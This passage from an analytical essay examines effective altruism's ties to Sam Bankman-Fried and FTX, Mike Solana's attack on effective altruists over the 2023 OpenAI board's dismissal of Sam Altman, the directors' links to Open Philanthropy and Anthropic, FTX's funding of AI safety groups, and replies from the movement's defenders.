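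An AI safety researcher with friends in that group has given a harsher account of the same years. In late 2020 one of these friends asked whether it would be good for Bankman-Fried to become very successful, and the researcher guessed that it would. The researcher later called it foolish to have considered only whether he meant well and not what harm he might do along the way. The friend had tried to warn others and remembered people answering, in effect, that if sociopaths were going to hold power, they might as well be effective altruists. If this second-hand memory of private conversations is accurate, some members excused a man's bad conduct because of his good aims, a habit that critics attribute to the movement's ethics.

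Defenders reply that professional investors missed the fraud too. Sequoia, BlackRock, Temasek and others had put about $2 billion into FTX, and its own employees kept their savings there. A law firm's investigation for Effective Ventures, a charity MacAskill helped found, concluded that nobody at the charity had known of the fraud. This is a good reply to the charge that the movement should have detected the theft. It is a weaker reply to the charge that the movement misjudged Bankman-Fried's character, because some effective altruists had worked with him and the investors had not. MacAskill has since said that he trusted venture capitalists' checks too much, and that effective altruists should assume their own people are no more honest than anyone else.

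### The good name

The claim about reputation has the best support, and insiders have largely admitted it. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to put him in touch with Bankman-Fried as a possible investor. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill answered "Very much so!" He also praised Bankman-Fried on podcasts and lent his name to the Future Fund, and he now considers lending his name the main way he tied their reputations together. After the collapse he wrote that if the goodwill of his ideas had "laundered fraud", he was ashamed. 80,000 Hours added a note to its old interview with Bankman-Fried, withdrawing its presentation of him as a positive example.

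The movement had a financial interest in thinking well of Sam Bankman-Fried. According to Morris, he had donated $36.5 million to its organisations by the middle of 2022. In *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, Táíwò and Stein warned that unless the movement changed course, it would become a "playground for wealthy donors", like many charitable drives before it.

It is harder to say how much the good name helped FTX. Sequoia published a profile on its website that listed ethical behaviour as FTX's competitive advantage, and the writer said he would trust Bankman-Fried with his money over the libertarians who ran other exchanges. But Sequoia had already invested and had good reason to flatter FTX. The anonymous reviewer who examined the movement's role thought it made a small but real contribution. Investors and customers had come to FTX mainly to make money, and much of the flattering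 coverage was about Bankman-Fried's political donations.

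## Solana's attack on effective altruists in AI safety

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it but giving no examples. OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a business of the same name. Its directors were responsible for the non-profit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and investors had no vote. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered Altman a job, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him there. He was reinstated within five days. Of the four directors who had voted him out, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

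In *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, published that week, Solana blamed effective altruists for the dismissal. Much of the essay is abuse, some of it very funny, but it also contains an argument.

### Status, faith and a rival company

Solana's argument starts with the claim that nobody on OpenAI's non-profit board held equity in the business. Even a greedy director usually wants the company to do well, because he owns part of it. But Solana wrote that "with no economic incentive in play, status dictates everything".

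He then argued that the directors wanted the good opinion of a small circle of effective altruists and Rationalists, an overlapping community that formed around online writing on reasoning and AI risk. He called them "decels", short for decelerationists, a hostile name for people who want AI development slowed. In his account, Eliezer Yudkowsky had the most status among them, and Solana called him their atheist pope. Solana argued that the directors did not care about ordinary people's approval, so the fury of the rest of the industry could not restrain them.

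Solana described the circle's beliefs as a religion, with blog posts for scripture and an evil machine god. He was kinder about effective altruism's early years, when by his account it funded important work that others neglected, including research in mathematics and biology. He said fear of AI then overtook the other causes and became "a kind of obsessive faith for atheists". He also argued that any small, insular group becomes irrational, whatever it believes. This argument does not depend on whether the effective altruists were wrong about AI, and he did not try to show that they were.

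Finally, Solana wrote that two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were "wed to" Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. This fits poorly with his opening claim that the directors had no economic motive, which would mean that Moskovitz's shares explain little. If the shares do explain the vote, Solana's theory about status is unnecessary. He left open whether the directors were greedy or sincere, though he leaned towards sincere.

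Solana also criticized his own side. During the crisis, many technology enthusiasts had cheered for Microsoft, which looked likely to get OpenAI's staff and knowledge for almost nothing. Solana asked how so much power in one corporation, and that corporation's closeness to Washington, would affect censorship and competition. He wondered whether the industry had become a cult too. He ended by asking, "But why were we cheering?", though he still thought the technology was probably better off with Microsoft than with the Rationalists.

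Microsoft did not get the control he feared. It held a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board for some months and gave it up in July 2024. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the business.

Solana's omission of FTX is hardest to understand here, because FTX had invested far more in Anthropic than Moskovitz is known to have.

### The directors' ties

Toner did have ties to Open Philanthropy. She had worked there, and it had provided $55 million to launch the Georgetown University research centre where she was a director. Open Philanthropy had also promised OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Toner joined it the same year. In a footnote to *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott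 Alexander, a defender of the movement, treats Toner as having taken over Karnofsky's seat.

McCauley's connection to Open Philanthropy was looser. She sat on the British board of Effective Ventures, the charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism, and, like Toner, advised the Centre for the Governance of AI. Open Philanthropy funded both organisations. These roles make her an established effective altruist, but "wed to Open Philanthropy" overstates the connection. Alexander says he doesn't know how she got her seat on OpenAI's board.

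Moskovitz did own part of Anthropic. He joined its first funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million and was led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a large donor to AI safety. By 2025 the holding was reportedly worth about $500 million, and Moskovitz and his wife had moved it into a non-profit vehicle. Nobody has shown that Toner or McCauley stood to gain from it, and Solana himself called the link "apparently tenuous". He missed a closer link, Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

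Solana's account is weakest on the vote count. The board had six members, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and removing Altman took four votes. Toner and McCauley cast two. The other two came from D'Angelo, who ran a competing product, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. Sutskever later confirmed under oath that he had a financial interest in the business, so Solana was wrong that no director had a stake. Solana's theory of status also cannot explain why Sutskever would risk his own fortune by voting to remove Altman.

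The evidence for Yudkowsky's influence is a post welcoming the change of chief executive and a later denial that he had any influence. Solana found the denial suspicious because nobody had asked for it. Neither shows that any director consulted Yudkowsky.

### Why the board acted

Solana relied on a memo in which OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, blamed a breakdown in communication and ruled out wrongdoing over money or safety. Solana took this to mean that the board had changed history because Altman was "a bad texter".

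Later accounts suggest that the directors' complaint was about honesty. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had examined more than 30,000 documents. The firm found that trust had broken down, and said the decision to remove Altman did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also said his conduct did not require his removal. The full report has never been published, and Altman was already back as chief executive when the board hired the firm.

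In an interview that May, Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. She also said he had lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper on how companies signal their intentions. The paper said Anthropic had shown restraint by delaying its chatbot, while OpenAI had set off a scramble among its rivals. Solana had mentioned her criticism of the company as an obvious reason to remove her. A chief executive might well object to a director publishing such criticism, but that wouldn't entitle him to mislead her colleagues.

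In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. Solana had guessed that rapid progress in the laboratory had frightened Sutskever, or that the effective altruists had talked him into removing Altman. The testimony suggests that Sutskever brought the case to the effective altruists.

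Some of the testimony supports Solana, though. Sutskever said that on the weekend after the dismissal the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI, and he recalled that Toner was the most supportive. He also called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. The merger idea seems less strange given OpenAI's charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that came close to building human-level AI first. But the discussion shows that the gossip about an affinity with Anthropic had some basis.

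The charter also explains the remark Solana found most damning. According to the New York Times, Toner told OpenAI's executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. Solana reported that it "would fulfill" her mission, a stronger claim. Toner's remark, as the Times reported it, was a defensible reading of the rules she had agreed to serve under, but it was a terrible thing to tell frightened employees, many of whom were waiting to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion.

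### FTX's money in AI safety

The financial links that Solana left out went through the Future Fund and through Anthropic.

In their resignation statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned that the Future Fund probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised. Two of the five signatories later moved to leading AI companies, Leopold Aschenbrenner to OpenAI's safety staff and Avital Balwit to Anthropic as chief of staff to its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

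Money that FTX had already given away might belong to its customers. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make advanced AI pursue its designers' aims, said it would return $1.25 million. Effective Ventures agreed to pay the bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The estate also sought records from the Center for AI Safety about the $6.5 million it had received from FTX. That centre organised the 2023 statement in which hundreds of researchers and executives compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

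At least one grantee already distrusted Bankman-Fried when it took the money. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, the Rationalists' main forum. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Beckstead and colleagues had posted their statement, a Lightcone staff member said he had long thought Bankman-Fried was dishonest and had warned colleagues about him. He accepted a grant anyway, partly because better-intentioned donors would then have more to spend elsewhere, and he also expected fewer conditions. Another commenter suggested that grantees should state such doubts publicly when they accept money. If Lightcone had done so, people outside the circle might have heard the warning before November 2022.

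The investment in Anthropic was much larger. In April 2022 Bankman-Fried led a $580 million funding round, to which Alameda contributed $500 million while already drawing on FTX customers' deposits. Anthropic had raised only $124 million before that, so about 70% of its total funding after the round came from him. Amodei has since said that he saw warning signs and therefore kept Bankman-Fried off the board and sold him non-voting shares.

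The estate sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, with an Abu Dhabi state fund the largest buyer. That was more than two and a half times the purchase price and about a sixth of customers' $8 billion in losses. Anthropic's valuation has since risen sharply. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that each of the company's seven co-founders owns about 1.8% of it and has pledged 80% of their wealth, a pledge worth roughly $5.4 billion each. Those figures imply a valuation of around $375 billion. The estate held just under 8% when the sales began, which would be worth about $30 billion at that valuation, though later share issues would have reduced the percentage considerably.

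Bankman-Fried paid for a large part of Anthropic's early growth with money that was not his, and some of the field's best-known organisations had to deal with the consequences. This does not show that the recipients knew of the fraud. The funding also gave him no say over Toner and McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board rather than Anthropic's.

### The writers who joined the scandals

Others made the connection almost at once. On 27 November 2023, MetaFilter's *Effective obfuscation* (2023) quoted an essay by Molly White that named Bankman-Fried's rise and fall and Altman's removal as the two events that brought Silicon Valley's philosophies to public notice. Wenar (2024), a philosopher at Stanford, also discussed the two together. He called effective altruism "a secular religion of the elites" and wrote that its followers had filled OpenAI's board, although they held only two of its six seats.

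Critics have since used the link for political attacks. The conservative columnist David Strom (2026) made the charge in his headline, *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*. The financial claim has some basis for 2022 but very little for Anthropic today, since later investors have put in many times what FTX did. The same month, *Effective altruism* (Carroll, 2026) called the movement the "atheist religion of the global tech elite". This language is very close to Solana's, though there is no evidence that Carroll borrowed it.

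By then the Trump administration had also taken up the attack. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) quotes a Department of War post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism" and reports that opponents of regulation were using the movement to discredit wider worries about AI. The officials' remarks quoted in the article are about AI and the military and do not mention FTX.

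### Replies from the movement's defenders

Alexander published his defence about a week after Solana's essay. It doesn't name Solana, but it responds to the hostility toward effective altruism that his essay shared. Alexander joked that the only thing the movement's critics agreed on was that it had done nothing except endorse Bankman-Fried and bungle the OpenAI coup.

He replied with a list of results. He estimated that effective altruists had saved about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria, and were saving around 50,000 a year. He compared this with ending American deaths from guns (20,000 a year), AIDS (13,000) and melanoma (8,000), and preventing an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 (3,000), a total of 44,000. He agreed that FTX was "genuinely bad", but thought an alliance with a swindler and a failed dismissal were minor by comparison with the lives saved.

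Alexander's list is a strong answer to anyone who says the movement has achieved nothing, but it doesn't answer Solana well, because he had conceded that the early work was valuable and was complaining about who should control AI. Parts of the list support that complaint. Alexander counts "majority control of OpenAI for one wild weekend" as an accomplishment, along with control of Anthropic, and in a footnote he names Bankman-Fried among Anthropic's original investors. He also wrote that protecting the movement and helping it grow filled his first hundred priorities, ahead of learning to make fewer mistakes, which Solana could have quoted as proof of the insularity he described.

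Criticism also came from inside the movement. In the forum discussion of Alexander (2023), the forecaster Eli Lifland agreed that effective altruism had done some very good things but denied that the essay showed it had been good for the world on balance. He pointed out that its most committed members mostly consider long-term risks, above all AI, more important than malaria. By their own ranking, then, the overall judgment depends on the AI work, whose effects are harder to assess. Alexander credits effective altruists with a training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, that made ChatGPT possible. If they are right about the danger of AI, that contribution may have done harm. He also credits them with helping persuade OpenAI to devote a fifth of its resources to controlling future superintelligence, but OpenAI disbanded the team assigned to that work in May 2024.

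Tallinn conceded more, telling the news site Semafor during the crisis that it showed the "fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world shouldn't rely on them. The admission went against his own interest, since he had helped pay for several such schemes. It also weighs against Solana's view that the affair was a reason to leave a successful chief executive in charge. If a board with full legal power to dismiss him can't make the dismissal last, the case for outside regulation gets stronger.

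Another objection is that a donor's crimes have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. The economist John Quiggin made the general point in *In defence of effective altruism* (John Q, 2023), which called "someone bad asserts p, therefore p is bad" the worst form of ad hominem argument. He had Bankman-Fried in mind and was defending aid to the poor, and he found some of the movement's other ideas bizarre, but the same reasoning applies to AI risk. Whether a highly capable AI system would escape human control depends on how such systems work, not on Bankman-Fried's conduct or believers' motives. Solana's claim that people join for the status therefore cannot settle the matter, even if it is accurate.

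The crimes do matter for trust. Someone who can't judge the technical arguments has to decide which experts to believe, and may reasonably ask who paid them and how well they judge character. That is a reason to look for people who worry about AI but owe the movement nothing, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who made modern AI possible.

### Solana's view since 2023

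Solana returned to the subject in March 2024 with an essay on Google's Gemini, whose image generator had produced racially diverse Nazis. He described a "safety" system that rewrote users' requests to add diversity before they reached the model. This helps explain why he hoped, in his OpenAI essay, that Altman's victory would end the company's censorship and take off "the AI safety wheels". He used "safety" to mean both policing what chatbots say and preventing catastrophe, though most of the people he attacked cared mainly about preventing catastrophe.

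No signed essay by Solana from 2025 or 2026 on effective altruism, Anthropic or AI risk has turned up. He may have discussed these subjects on his podcast or on X, but there is no basis for saying he has softened or hardened his views.

Solana's publication, Pirate Wires, has continued to criticize effective altruism. Its article *meet effective altruisms new kingmakers* (August 2026) comes closest to connecting FTX's collapse with AI safety. The article recalls that Bankman-Fried's fall made effective altruism widely known and seemed to finish it, then predicts a revival funded by employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the article, well over $100 billion pledged to philanthropy could become available when the companies go public, and much of it would pass through a few organisations such as Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. The article has no visible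 byline, and its reporter's views can't be attributed to Solana.

It also contains a fact that fits poorly with his 2023 theory that the fear of AI came from a small circle with no money at stake. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the two companies signed a statement urging the White House to slow their employers down, and many of them are about to become rich from their shares in those companies. Solana had also explained Altman's calls for regulation as a way of appeasing that circle. Yet Altman no longer has any effective altruists on his board to appease, and in September 2026 Forlini reported that he was among the executives loudly warning about AI.

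In February 2026 Solana's employer, Founders Fund, helped lead a $30 billion investment in Anthropic. Solana did not choose the investment, but he now works for one of Anthropic's investors.
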